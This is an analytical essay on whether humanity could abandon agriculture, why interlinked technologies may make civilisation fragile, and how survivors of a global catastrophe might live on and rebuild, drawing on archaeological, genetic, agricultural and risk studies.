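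Older methods could not easily fill the gap. Manure only recycles nitrogen, and much of today's manure comes from animals that ate fertilised grain. Beans and peas add new nitrogen to the soil, but in late nineteenth-century western Europe they typically yielded less than half as much as cereals. The 48 per cent is not a forecast of deaths, because rich countries turn a lot of their grain into meat and fuel, and people could stretch a smaller harvest by eating more of it directly. Taken at face value, though, the estimate implies that farming without synthetic nitrogen could feed a little over 4 billion people, nearly 700 times as many as foraging could.

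### Diamond, Harari, and the comparison with ants

Diamond, a physiologist who later wrote *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, thought that farming had been a disaster for most of the people who took it up. He wrote that one group of San foragers in the Kalahari spent only 12 to 19 hours a week getting food. Skeletons from Greece and Turkey suggest that men's average height fell from about 175 centimetres at the end of the ice age to about 160 by 3000 BC. People at Dickson Mounds in Illinois took up intensive maize farming around AD 1150. Compared with the skeletons of earlier foragers there, the farmers' skeletons show nearly 50 per cent more tooth defects caused by malnutrition, four times as much anaemia and three times as many bone lesions from infection. Diamond blamed a diet of a few starchy crops, the risk of crop failure, and crowding, which helps disease spread.

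His explanation of why people farmed anyway is a version of the ratchet. As bands grew at the end of the ice age, they had to limit their numbers or find more food. Bands that chose more food outgrew the others and drove them off the good land, so even a band that refused to farm could lose the option of foraging.

Harari calls farming a luxury trap. Each step, such as sowing a little more grain or weeding a little more carefully, looked like an improvement, and people could not foresee where it would lead. Reliance on one food exposed villages to drought. Full granaries attracted thieves, so the villagers had to build walls and stand guard. The changes took generations, and by the time the drawbacks were clear nobody remembered living any other way. In his account people had also lost the land they needed for foraging, which alone would have been enough to prevent a return.

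Gowdy and Krall (2015), in *The economic origins of ultrasociality*, compare human farmers with ants and termites. They call a species ultrasocial if it has a complex division of labour, city-states and almost complete dependence on agriculture. On their account, food producers gain from managing inputs, dividing up the work and operating on a larger scale, so bigger groups do better. The groups that exploit these gains best outcompete others and expand. This competition favours large populations and heavy use of land, whether or not the members benefit, and individuals lose autonomy.

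A farming society that tried to return to foraging by having fewer children might lose its land to growing neighbours before it was small enough to do so. This argument depends on strong competition between groups, so it seems less convincing for periods when neighbours mostly traded.

### Were early farmers worse off?

In an invited response to Gowdy and Krall's article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, titled *Agriculture increases individual fitness*, Kovaka, Santana and colleagues (2016) argue that human societies are not evolutionary individuals in the way that ant colonies are. A leafcutter colony reproduces as a unit, by sending out queens, while nearly all its workers leave no offspring. In a human society most people can have children of their own, so natural selection acts mainly on individual people. Kovaka and colleagues also warn against confusing fitness with health. A farmer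 who is often ill and raises three children has higher fitness than a healthy forager who raises two. Farming could therefore have spread because it increased the fitness of the people who took it up, even if it made them less healthy.

This is a good objection to explaining farming by selection among whole societies, but it doesn't weaken the case that farming was a trap, and perhaps strengthens it. A trap has to offer some advantage to those who enter it. If Diamond were right that farming brought early farmers no advantage, "mistake" would be a better word. If the advantage was more surviving children, the resulting population growth also prevented a return to foraging.

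The skeletons are harder to interpret than Diamond's article suggests. In 1992 James Wood and colleagues pointed out that bone lesions take time to form. A person who dies of an infection within days has none, while a person who survives it for years does, so more lesions could even mean better survival. Ages at death in a cemetery can also give a misleading life expectancy. Diamond reports that life expectancy at birth at Dickson Mounds seemed to fall from 26 years to 19. But a growing population has a larger share of children, so children make up more of the dead even if each child's chance of survival is unchanged. Part of the apparent fall may be due to the farmers having more babies.

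Farming did not harm health equally everywhere. Tooth decay became much more common among people who took up maize in North America, but prehistoric people in Thailand who took up rice show no clear decline in dental health. Richard Lee, whose fieldwork among the San supplied the best-known figures for foragers' short working week, later included toolmaking, cooking and other chores and reached about 40 hours or more. The drop in height is harder to dismiss, though migration may account for some of it.

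There is little evidence on whether foragers or farmers were more violent. Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race?* expresses doubt that foragers suffered less murder, rape and kidnapping, and points out that people with fixed addresses have to deal with the same neighbours repeatedly, which may restrain them. The evidence on famine favours Diamond's side. J. Colette Berbesque and colleagues compared societies in 2014 and found that foragers had less famine than farmers after accounting for the quality of the land.

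Most people now live much longer than foragers or early farmers did. Nearly half of children in both kinds of society died before adulthood, while today fewer than one in twenty dies before the age of five. World life expectancy was about 30 in 1800 and is above 70 now. Large populations helped bring this about because they include more potential inventors and enough customers to support specialists such as doctors and chemists. Freethought Blogs' *Agriculture was a mistake* (2016) criticizes Diamond for never defining "mistake", and its title refers to the billions who would not exist without farming. Philosophers disagree about whether coming into existence is good for a person, but a judgment of farming is at least incomplete if it ignores nearly everyone alive.

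There would be too many farmers to live on wild food even if every farmer since the Stone Age had been taller and happier than the foragers. Diamond's evidence is relevant to whether anyone should want to go back to foraging and to how much harm farming has done, but it has little bearing on whether people could go back.

### Societies that gave up farming

If population size is the main obstacle, farmers should be able to return to foraging where they are few and wild food is plentiful, or where their numbers have already fallen. A handful of cases can test this prediction.

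The best-studied group thought to have returned from farming to foraging is the Mlabri, nomads in the hills of northern Thailand, where almost everyone else farms. They number about 300, though some estimates are as low as 100, according to *Genetic evidence supports linguistic affinity of Mlabri*. Foragers who have long lived apart, such as the !Kung of southern Africa or the Andaman Islanders, share few or no maternal lineages with the farmers around them. But in 2005 *Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group* reported that the Mlabri's one maternal lineage also occurs among farming hill tribes, as do all the variants found in the Mlabri at nine other places in the genome. The paper concluded that the Mlabri probably descend from farmers, but acknowledged that the genetic data could not prove it.

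Critics objected that the study had left out neighbouring peoples, among them the Htin, whose language is the likely source of Mlabri. A later study, *Contrasting maternal and paternal genetic variation of hunter-gatherer groups in Thailand*, included them. It used complete sequences of the DNA that passes only through mothers, and long stretches of the Y chromosome, which passes only through fathers. The results suggest that a tiny group with one maternal and two paternal lineages, most likely from the Htin, founded the Mlabri within the past 1,000 years. This fits rather well with a local legend in which farming villagers sent two children away down a river on a raft, and the children survived in the forest.

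Waters (2005), in *Comment on "Recent Origin and Cultural Reversion of a Hunter–Gatherer Group"*, argues that it is too simple to ask whether the Mlabri descend from ancient foragers or runaway farmers. Most highlanders in Southeast Asia both farm and gather wild food, and some trade with the Mlabri, who are at the foraging end of this range. If so, the Mlabri's founders probably knew how to live in the forest before they moved there, and their descendants could still get things from farmers. The change was small, and the few people who made it had a whole forest to live in.

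The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, some 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, had no farmers to trade with. Their Polynesian ancestors were farmers who settled the islands around 1500, but their tropical crops would not grow in the cool climate, so they lived on seals, fish, shellfish and seabirds. The population was perhaps 2,000 when a British ship arrived in 1791. The islands cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, so food from the sea supported the Moriori at some fifty times the density of Diamond's typical foragers. The settlers were also few when they gave up farming, and their numbers grew only as far as the wild food allowed.

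Neolithic Britain is the one case that involved a large population. Stevens and Fuller, in *Did Neolithic farming fail?* (2012), argue that cereal farming arrived in about 4000 BC but did not last. In their account, Britons lived mainly by herding between 3300 and 1500 BC, and cultivation returned on a large scale only in the Middle Bronze Age. They base this on radiocarbon dates from charred plant remains, which show that cereal grains became scarce in the middle of the period while people went on gathering hazelnuts.

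The population shrank too. Archaeologists estimate such changes by counting radiocarbon dates from each century, assuming that more people leave more datable remains. By this measure, mainland Britain's population had fallen to about a quarter of its earlier level by around 2350 BC. The method is crude because the number of dates also depends on where archaeologists dig and what they choose to date. But *Neolithic population crash in northwest Europe associated with agricultural crisis* describes a similar pattern over a wider area, with rapid growth from about 4000 to 3600 BC and then a decline until about 3000 BC. It suggests that a worsening climate may have reduced cereal yields.

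In *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, Bishop tests the British claim against plant remains from Scotland and doubts that it holds everywhere. Cereal growing seems to have varied from place to place, and may even have expanded on some islands while it declined on the mainland. It's also unclear whether poor harvests reduced the population or a smaller population turned to herding because it was less work than ploughing. Either way, the Britons who stopped growing cereals kept their cattle and sheep, so they still depended on domesticated species, even with far fewer people to feed.

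Scandinavia provides only weak evidence that farmers returned to foraging. Farming reached the south of the region in about 4000 BC, but some centuries later people on the coasts of eastern Sweden and on the islands of Gotland and Åland were living mostly by fishing and hunting seals. Archaeologists call them the Pitted Ware culture, after the small pits that decorate their pots, and have long debated whether they were farmers who had returned to fishing and hunting. In 2012 Pontus Skoglund and colleagues published DNA from three Pitted Ware people and a farmer from western Sweden, all about 5,000 years old. The farmer was genetically closest to people who now live in southern Europe and the seal hunters to northern Europeans, so they belonged to different populations. Later samples show the same pattern. Most of the seal hunters therefore seem to descend from foragers who had never farmed,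 although a few farmers may have joined them. Farming did retreat along parts of that coast, which the Baltic's seals and fish made easier.

### Irreversible for the present population

The ratchet prevents the present population from giving up farming, at least within a human lifetime, but the species could survive without it. Six million foragers would be plenty to continue the species, and the Mlabri and Moriori show that people whose ancestors farmed can learn to live without farming. Whether a civilisation could regain farming after losing it is a separate question, which depends on seeds, soils and skills.

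Returning to foraging without mass deaths would require low birth rates. If women everywhere had about 1.6 children each, as in many rich countries, each generation would be about three quarters the size of the one before. Once today's large young generations had grown old, the population would halve roughly every 70 years. One halving would bring it down to what farming could feed without synthetic nitrogen. Reaching 6 million would take about 25 generations, or 700 years, and forests and game would have to recover in that time.

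## How linked technologies make a civilisation fragile

Giving up farming without mass deaths would take centuries, and meanwhile most people would rely on the machines, fuel and fertiliser that keep harvests large. Manheim's fragile world hypothesis is the fullest argument that such a system must eventually fail. According to the hypothesis, indefinite technological development makes complete collapse almost certain.

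Manheim's 2020 paper adds to the vulnerable world hypothesis of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home. Manheim argues that a civilisation could collapse even if it drew only white and grey balls, because new inventions rely on earlier ones and the whole system becomes more fragile as they accumulate. He compares this to exploring a mine so carelessly that the roof falls in.

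Strict policing might stop someone from building the home-made bomb, but it would do little about fragility, which mostly comes from ordinary firms saving money. Manheim therefore wants research funders to invest in technologies that make systems more resilient.

### Essential parts and substitutes

Manheim starts with a system that works only while all of its N parts work. If part i has a probability F_i of failing in a given year, and the parts fail independently, the chance that the system fails that year is

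1 − ∏(1 − F_i)

The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all the parts are multiplied together, which gives the chance that every part works. If a system has 100 essential parts, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that they all work that year is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. The system therefore has a 63 per cent chance of failing that year.

If every part has a substitute that fails independently, also with a 1 per cent chance each year, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1 in 10,000. The whole system of 100 parts and 100 substitutes then has about a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. It has twice as many parts as before but is much less fragile, so complexity alone does not cause fragility.

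Substitutes help much less when they can fail for the same reason as the things they replace. If one failure in ten has a cause that also disables the substitute, such as a power cut, the system's chance of failing goes back up to about 10 per cent.

The formula gives the chance that something essential fails, but not how long the failure lasts or how many parts fail together. If the same 100 parts have no substitutes and fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in one year is below one in a million. Manheim accepts that many independent failures are extremely unlikely to coincide, so his case for complete collapse relies on failures that spread or share a cause.

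Manheim's main example is farming. A farm once needed a family to run it, a blacksmith to make ploughs and horseshoes, and animals to pull the ploughs. Losing any of these would eventually have stopped the work, but the farm depended on few things, neighbours could lend a replacement, and a lame horse on one farm did not stop work on the next. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, computer chips, the factories that make the chips, and an internet connection. Thousands of farms rely on the same satellites and factories, so one fault could affect them all. Manheim thinks the risk is probably not critical yet but that the dependence is growing.

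### What collapse would require

The hypothesis rests on three assumptions about the future. In at least one critical system, such as farming, communication or transport, new technology must keep favouring efficiency over resilience. Resources must not become so plentiful that spare capacity costs almost nothing. Weaknesses must also stay hard to find before they cause a failure.

The assumption about plentiful resources has held up well so far. Britain is far richer than it was a century ago, yet London still has only about three days' food. The assumption about efficiency is less secure. Manheim himself mentions computing spread over many machines, which can be cheaper and more robust than a single large computer. Rooftop solar panels with batteries could do something similar for electricity, although many home systems switch off in a power cut unless the owner has bought extra equipment.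 If better methods of analysis found most weaknesses in advance, engineers could add backups exactly where they were needed, and the third assumption would fail.

Even a fragile system need not bring down a civilisation. For that, Manheim adds three conditions:

1. No simpler alternative: people rely on complex systems that they cannot replace with simpler ones.
2. Rare failures: systems fail so seldom that they grow far beyond what people could repair or replace in time.
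3. Linked failures: failures spread from one system to another, or many systems depend on the same thing.

Manheim supports the claim about alternatives with examples of path dependence, in which earlier choices limit later ones. Farmers scrap old equipment, and older techniques disappear when the workers who knew them leave. Software is a clearer case, because going back to an old program may require a newer system that imitates the old computer.

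Still, people may be able to replace farming with something no simpler. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States could feed itself if farming stopped. It proposes growing edible bacteria on natural gas, as companies already do to make animal feed. Even with no warning, and with food stocks at their lowest point of the year, the country could probably build enough factories before its reserves ran out. This is reassuring if a disease kills every crop, but much less so if industry fails, because the factories need steel, gas, electricity and builders.

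The formula's condition that failures be rare limits its use. A system that failed in 63 per cent of years would not grow for long, since its users would add substitutes or abandon it. Most systems that survive therefore fail less often. Manheim worries that as firms fix the faults they find, failures become rarer and more systems come to depend on components with faults nobody has found. Serious security flaws in software have lasted for years through many versions, so by the time one causes trouble, users may be four or five versions past the last safe one.

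### Do failures spread?

After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which the tsunami had closed. The carmakers had tried to limit the risk in their supply chains but had not traced them far enough back. Later research on firms in consumer goods, health care and manufacturing found that 12 to 13 per cent of their direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further back.

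The pigment shortage shows how a shared cause can stay hidden, but it did little harm. Ford temporarily restricted orders for some black and red vehicles, and customers could choose another colour. Manheim's other cases also ended without major harm. In 2019, a fault at Salesforce, whose software many companies use to manage their customers, briefly stopped sales work across several industries. The Spectre flaw affected processors from rival manufacturers because they all used the same technique to run faster, but it did not shut down the world's computers. These examples are better evidence that many systems share weak points than that one failure will bring down the rest.

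*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a failure in one system will not necessarily spread to those connected to it, because other suppliers, emergency services and fallback procedures can contain it. *Assessing the Macroeconomic Impacts of Disasters* (2025) uses a model of the chemical industry in South Holland, a Dutch province, to show how much such alternatives matter. In a flexible version of the economy, imports prevent shortages until the industry has lost 10 per cent of its output. Beyond that, imports cannot rise further and rationing begins. In a rigid version, with almost no imports, rationing begins at once and turns into a cascade at a 60 per cent loss, much earlier than in the flexible version.

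Imports can help only if another region is still producing. A worldwide shock would therefore make every region behave more like the rigid version, however flexible it had been in ordinary years.

### Networks, markets and deliberate design

Manheim acknowledges that computer networks are an awkward case for his argument. They have enormous numbers of parts that fail often, but the networks are not fragile, because engineers designed them to route around faults and keep several copies of important data. He answers that such designs cope with the faults their engineers expected. Firms also look for the cheapest number of backups that meets a target, which leaves little to spare when something unexpected happens. This seems right, but it limits his claim to complex systems that nobody has paid to make resilient.

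Markets provide some resilience without a plan, because a shortage raises prices and gives other firms a reason to step in. British retailers kept their shelves stocked in recent crises partly by switching suppliers. Manheim replies that many markets are consolidating, and that the banks of 2007 had become so large and connected that they endangered each other. He also argues that a firm can lose at most everything it has, so if its failure would cost other people ten times as much, it has no financial reason to prevent the rest of the damage. This makes resilience a public good, like clean air, and firms left to themselves will invest too little in it.

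That argument is sound, but it leaves out that governments can supply public goods. After the financial crisis, for example, regulators made large banks hold more capital to absorb losses. The harder problem may be that backups tend to be copies of the original. In an ecosystem, several different species may do the same job, and a disease that kills one often spares the others. Engineers usually remove such duplication, and a second copy of a program has the same bugs as the first.

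*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) defines a global catastrophe as roughly the death of a tenth of humanity or more. It distinguishes the hazard, which is the event that starts the catastrophe, from vulnerability, the features of society that make the damage worse, and amplification, the process by which the damage grows. It also includes latent risk, which has no effect until conditions change. A lost skill is an example, because nobody misses it until the newer method fails.

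Some writers think civilisation is becoming more vulnerable because the world is more interconnected, has lost diversity, and relies more on technology that no single person fully understands. They borrow an image of 100 ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. In the same way, connection can make small disasters rarer but a very large one more likely.

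If the image is accurate, it is hard to learn much from the crises people have come through, because a safe system and a dangerous one could have the same record of handling small shocks well. When the container ship Ever Given blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, the delay cost billions of dollars in trade, but ships were moving again within a week. Arnscheidt and colleagues cite it as a small event with large effects, though it is also an example of recovery. Their framework is conceptual and does not estimate the probability of collapse. They cite Manheim on the loss of older methods, so their agreement with him on that point is not independent evidence.

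### How people lose skills

A simpler method is useful only if somebody still knows it. The usual example of lost skills is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By one estimate, about 4,000 people lived there when Europeans arrived. They had about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had hundreds more, including nets and barbed spears. Bone tools became rarer in Tasmania from about 8,000 years ago and disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

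Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explained such losses by the small number of people whom each Tasmanian could learn from. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous one. Copying is hard, so a typical learner ends up worse than the teacher by an amount α. Learners also vary by a spread β, and a lucky few surpass the teacher. The average skill z then changes in each generation by

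Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of people who learn from each other and ln is the natural logarithm. A larger group is more likely to include somebody exceptional for the next generation to copy. The skill declines if N is below e^(α/β − 0.577).

A skill that is hard to learn, with α eight times β, needs about 1,700 learners to survive. It would improve among 4,000 and slowly decay among 800, Henrich's rough figure for Tasmania after excluding children and older people and dividing the rest by sex. An easier skill, with α five times β, needs only about 80. The model therefore predicts that an isolated group will lose its most difficult techniques but may keep improving its simple ones. Henrich thinks this fits Tasmania, where stone tools became somewhat finer as bone tools disappeared.

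Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the example. They argue that children in small societies often learn mainly from their parents, and that population size would make no difference if everybody learned only that way. People can also make up for the loss of gifted teachers by practising more. In Tasmania, they accept bone points as the only tool that people certainly stopped making. Bone points were easy to make, and the Tasmanians went on to do harder things, such as weaving baskets and building seaworthy canoes. Of the eight studies Vaesen and colleagues reviewed that compared population with other explanations for complex toolkits, such as environmental risk, only two found a link with population.

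In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied that the original model already allowed for learning from parents. If people copy a parent most of the time and a better teacher occasionally, skills change more slowly, but the threshold stays the same. They cited laboratory experiments in which larger groups were better at keeping or improving skills. They also objected that many of the negative studies counted everyone in an ethnic or language group, whereas the model concerns the number of people in contact, who may come from several groups.

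The reply is convincing about the model, since a little selective copying is enough to produce the effect. But it leaves the Tasmanian evidence for another paper, and Vaesen and colleagues have the stronger case on that evidence so far. If bone points were easy to make and were the only certain loss, Tasmania is a poor example of a society losing its most difficult skills.

Industrial societies are more likely to lose a skill because they stop using it than because, as in Henrich's model, people keep trying to learn it and do it worse. People usually stop using an old industrial method because a new one is better, and the knowledge is lost when they retire. In the 1980s the United States made a secret material, codenamed Fogbank, for some of its nuclear warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that when the country needed more, the agency in charge had kept few records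 of the process and almost all the staff who understood it had gone. The agency relearned the process, but this took years and delayed work on the warheads. People trying to relearn a skill after a general failure might not have the money, laboratories and working economy that the agency had.

The skills of farming by hand and with animals are less likely to disappear altogether, because many millions of smallholders still use them. But most of these smallholders live far from the places that have given up the skills. A grain farmer in Iowa who suddenly needed to work with oxen could not easily learn from a farmer in Ethiopia, particularly without telephones or flights.

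### A few crops and a hidden weakness

According to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023), wheat, rice, maize and soybeans supply 57 per cent of the calories and 61 per cent of the protein in the human diet. That is more varied than an ant colony's single fungus, but varieties of one crop can share a weakness that their growers do not notice, as American maize varieties did in 1970.

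Most American maize is hybrid, bred by crossing two parent lines to get a more productive plant. Seed companies used to hire workers every summer to pull the tassels, the male flowers, off the seed-bearing plants so that they couldn't pollinate themselves. Breeders then found a type of maize in Texas that produced no working pollen. The trait passed from mother to offspring through the cytoplasm, the part of the cell outside the nucleus, so companies could breed it into their lines and save the labour. By 1970 about 85 per cent of American maize had Texas cytoplasm. The crop looked more varied than it was because farmers could buy many hybrids with different genes in the nucleus.

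A new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight produced a toxin especially harmful to maize with Texas cytoplasm. It spread north from the Gulf coast during one warm, wet summer and destroyed about 15 per cent of the US crop, with far heavier losses in parts of the South. Researchers in the Philippines had reported in the early 1960s that this cytoplasm made maize more vulnerable to the disease, but American seed companies had kept using it.

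This is a biological version of Manheim's pigment factory, with many suppliers and one shared cause of failure. But an important part of his argument is the loss of simpler methods, and here the simpler method was still available. Companies had kept seed with ordinary cytoplasm and knew how to remove tassels by hand. They grew extra seed over the winter in warmer places, and the national yield recovered in 1971, helped by weather less favourable to the fungus.

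The United States also coped with a larger loss in 1983, when its crop production fell by almost 30 per cent. The government had paid farmers to leave land idle because stocks were so large, and then a drought hit. Shops did not run short of food, because those stocks and other countries' harvests could absorb one bad year in one country. A failure lasting several years in every major growing region would be much harder to absorb.

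### Harvests without electricity, fuel or fertiliser

Moersdorf and colleagues modelled a worldwide loss of electricity that stops most industry and estimated how far yields of the four main crops would fall.

They divided the world's cropland into cells about nine kilometres across at the equator. For most cells they had estimates of the yield around 2010, the nitrogen and pesticide that farmers applied, the share of irrigated land, and the climate and soil. No world map of farm machinery existed, so they inferred its use from how farmers tilled the land. They then fitted an equation for each crop in which the logarithm of the expected yield is a weighted sum of these factors:

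ln(yield) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a factor, such as kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, and each b is its estimated effect. They fitted the equation on 80 per cent of the cells and tested it on the rest. They then predicted yields after the catastrophe by reducing the inputs to what farmers would have left.

In the first year, farmers use up what is in store. There is enough diesel to run the world's farm machinery for about a year, but only about an eighth of the usual synthetic nitrogen. Pesticides are similarly scarce, and irrigation that needs powered pumps stops at once. From the second year there is no fuel, synthetic fertiliser or pesticide. Cattle pull the ploughs, one for every five hectares, and their manure is the only added nitrogen, about 8 kilograms per hectare by the study's figures. American maize fields typically receive well over 100.

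| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, from second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

Soybeans do fairly well in the first year because bacteria help them take nitrogen from the air, but their yields drop when the machines stop. Across continents, losses are larger where farms use more industrial inputs. North America and Oceania lose almost 48 per cent in the second phase, and Europe and South America about 44 per cent. African yields fall by about 26 per cent in both phases, from a much lower starting point. In parts of Central Europe the loss could reach 75 per cent.

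These falls would not automatically cause an equal fall in population, since people could eat the cereals now fed to animals, more than a third of the world's total. But the grain would have to reach the cities, and the study assumes that some transport keeps working. Countries that import food would be in particular trouble, since most would probably lose between a quarter and a half of those imports.

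The study probably underestimates the fall in yields, because it compares places that use many inputs today with places that use few. Farmers who use few inputs already have suitable seed, tools, trained animals and the knowledge to farm that way, all of which a farmer who lost tractors and fertiliser in one season would lack. Maize seed would be a particular problem, because the offspring of hybrids are usually less productive and most farmers buy new seed each year. If seed companies stopped work, there might not be enough traditional seed to plant the land. An earlier estimate, which assumed that yields would return to pre-industrial levels, was a loss of about 60 per cent.

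The figures are also less exact than the table suggests. The model predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10 per cent without pesticides, an implausible result that the paper attributes to possible flaws in the data. It also overestimates yields where they are lowest. The broad finding that industrial farming would lose the most is more reliable than any single percentage.

The paper describes four possible causes of a worldwide failure of this kind. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere could damage electronics over a wide area, and a single one might affect the whole contiguous United States. A solar storm could destroy large transformers, which are built to order and take 12 to 24 months to replace. Cyberattacks could disable many grids, and a pandemic far deadlier than COVID-19 could keep workers at home until the grid broke down.

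Most of these would strike some regions harder than others. A global failure would need either an extreme event or a regional one that spread through trade. *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War* (Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger, 2024) argues that the damage from a nuclear war between major powers could spread this way, by cutting supply chains that industry elsewhere relies on. *It's time to consider global catastrophic food failures* (Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is a serious chance of an abrupt and unprecedented shock to the food system this century, from one cause or another. Both papers share some authors with the yield study, so the three are not independent assessments.

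The speed of repair would matter as much as the size of the first shock. If engineers restored power while farmers still had diesel, the larger losses of the second phase might never happen. Utilities could also reduce the danger by keeping spare transformers. They might get some warning of the worst solar storms, because the largest flares need a sunspot group that covers about a tenth of the Sun's surface, which astronomers would probably see in advance.

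## Whether survivors of a collapse could live on and rebuild

A loss of power, fuel and fertiliser that lasted for years could kill billions of people, but the collapse would be permanent only if nobody survived or if the survivors and their descendants never got farming and industry back. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a catastrophe that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 per cent, because it would also prevent every later generation from existing. If he is right, it matters a great deal how likely a collapse is to end in extinction, but there is little research on the question. According to *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, an interview published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, no university has a department for the subject. Governments also have little incentive to plan for a world in which their own country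 has probably gone.

### How many people would have to survive

Luisa Rodriguez, the researcher in that interview, published one of the most detailed estimates in 2020. She considered three catastrophes and asked whether people would die out within about a generation. She judged this "exceedingly unlikely" if half of humanity died and the climate and infrastructure were undamaged, and "very unlikely" if 90 per cent died and the survivors faced ruined infrastructure and a darkened sky. If 99.99 per cent died in similar conditions, she still judged extinction "fairly unlikely".

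Much of Rodriguez's confidence comes from how few people it takes to continue the species. She puts the minimum needed to avoid dangerous inbreeding at 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Even 1,000 is only one in eight million of the people now alive. But a small founding group can make inherited diseases more common. Several are unusually common among the roughly 10 million Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

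Rodriguez also expects survivors to live in many separate places. If G groups each have a probability q of dying out, independently of one another, the chance that they all die out is q^G. She takes 8 million survivors and supposes, very pessimistically, that each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If they live in 800 groups of 10,000, the chance of extinction is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If they live in 80 groups of 100,000, it is 45 per cent, but that assumes nearly everybody in a group the size of a small city would die 99 times out of 100, which she finds implausible.

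The result depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent, and Rodriguez acknowledges that the calculation understates the danger if they are not. If a single cause, such as a lingering pathogen, had a 5 per cent chance of killing every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5 per cent, however many groups there were. For the same reason, she worries more about survivors all living in one region, such as part of Australia, where a single drought or war could affect them all.

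Many survivors would not know how to feed themselves. Rodriguez takes this objection from Joseph Henrich, who describes well-equipped European explorers, such as the crew of the Franklin expedition in the Arctic, starving in places where local people lived well. She answers that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, and that tens of millions of them would probably keep both their skills and their land. Others could learn while living on leftover food, tools and fuel, which she thinks would last from a year to more than a decade, depending on how many people shared them. She also checked a popular survival handbook for the techniques that would have saved Henrich's explorers and found nearly all of them. The farmers are the stronger part of her answer, since finding a technique in a book is much easier than living by it.

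If only 800,000 people were left, they might be scattered in bands too small to last. Rodriguez roughly estimates that a band of ten would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. Petrol keeps for about five years and diesel for ten, and survivors could light beacons or repair radios, so she expects many bands to find each other unless they avoid contact for a whole generation. She estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

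She stresses that these are informed guesses. She reports spending about an hour on the chance that scattered bands would find each other, and an hour or two on whether the survivors would destroy each other by fighting.

Two philosophers have reached similar conclusions. Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that New Zealand and parts of Australia could survive even a full nuclear war with most of their technology and institutions intact. He puts the chance that nuclear war permanently destroys humanity's prospects within a century at about 1 in 1,000. William MacAskill notes in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that a catastrophe that killed 99 per cent of people would leave 80 million, about as many as lived 3,000 years ago. His chapter on collapse, summarised in the Happier World video *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, is also optimistic about rebuilding. MacAskill advised Rodriguez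 on her research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

The best place to survive depends on the disaster. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 documents and found nowhere that could withstand every kind of global catastrophe. Australia did best across the widest range, helped by its isolation and large harvests. But a remote country that can keep out a pandemic may still run short of imported fuel and spare parts. Jehn and colleagues counted how often the literature names each country or describes features it has. They offer their list as an illustration, since other countries might do as well.

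### Famine under a darkened sky

Nuclear war could threaten people far from any explosion. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, too high for rain to wash it out. The soot would dim sunlight and cool the surface for several years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would go without food.

In the smallest nuclear war modelled, India and Pakistan use 100 weapons, which produce 5 million tonnes of soot. Calories from major crops fall by 7 per cent over the first five years, and about 255 million people have no food by the end of the second year. In the largest, the United States and its allies fight Russia, and 4,400 warheads produce 150 million tonnes of soot. Crop calories fall by about 90 per cent within three or four years. The explosions kill 360 million people, and over 5 billion more lack food.

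The model used the world's 2010 population, 6.7 billion, so its worst case leaves about a billion people with enough to eat. This would be by far the deadliest famine in history, but a billion people is about a million times Rodriguez's minimum. The true number of survivors would probably be lower, because the model leaves out ruined infrastructure, fallout and refugees. Fallout alone seems unlikely to reduce the survivors below that minimum. Rodriguez starts from an old estimate that a 10,000-megaton war would cover 30 per cent of the northern hemisphere's land with fallout lethal to adults. Scaled down to today's roughly 2,500 megatons, the estimate falls to 7.5 per cent. Fallout over that area could still kill a great many people, because most of humanity lives on a small part of the land.

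Scientists disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would produce and how severe its effects would be, as Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* According to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), *nuclear winter* studies by Jon Reisner and colleagues predict less soot and milder effects. A US National Academies committee reviewed each step from explosion to famine for *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It found large uncertainties throughout, especially about what would burn in a modern city and how high the smoke would rise. The committee ran no models of its own. It proposed 2,000 warheads as a plausible large war, fewer than half the number in the 150-million-tonne case, and noted that earlier studies often assumed that countries would fire their whole arsenals.

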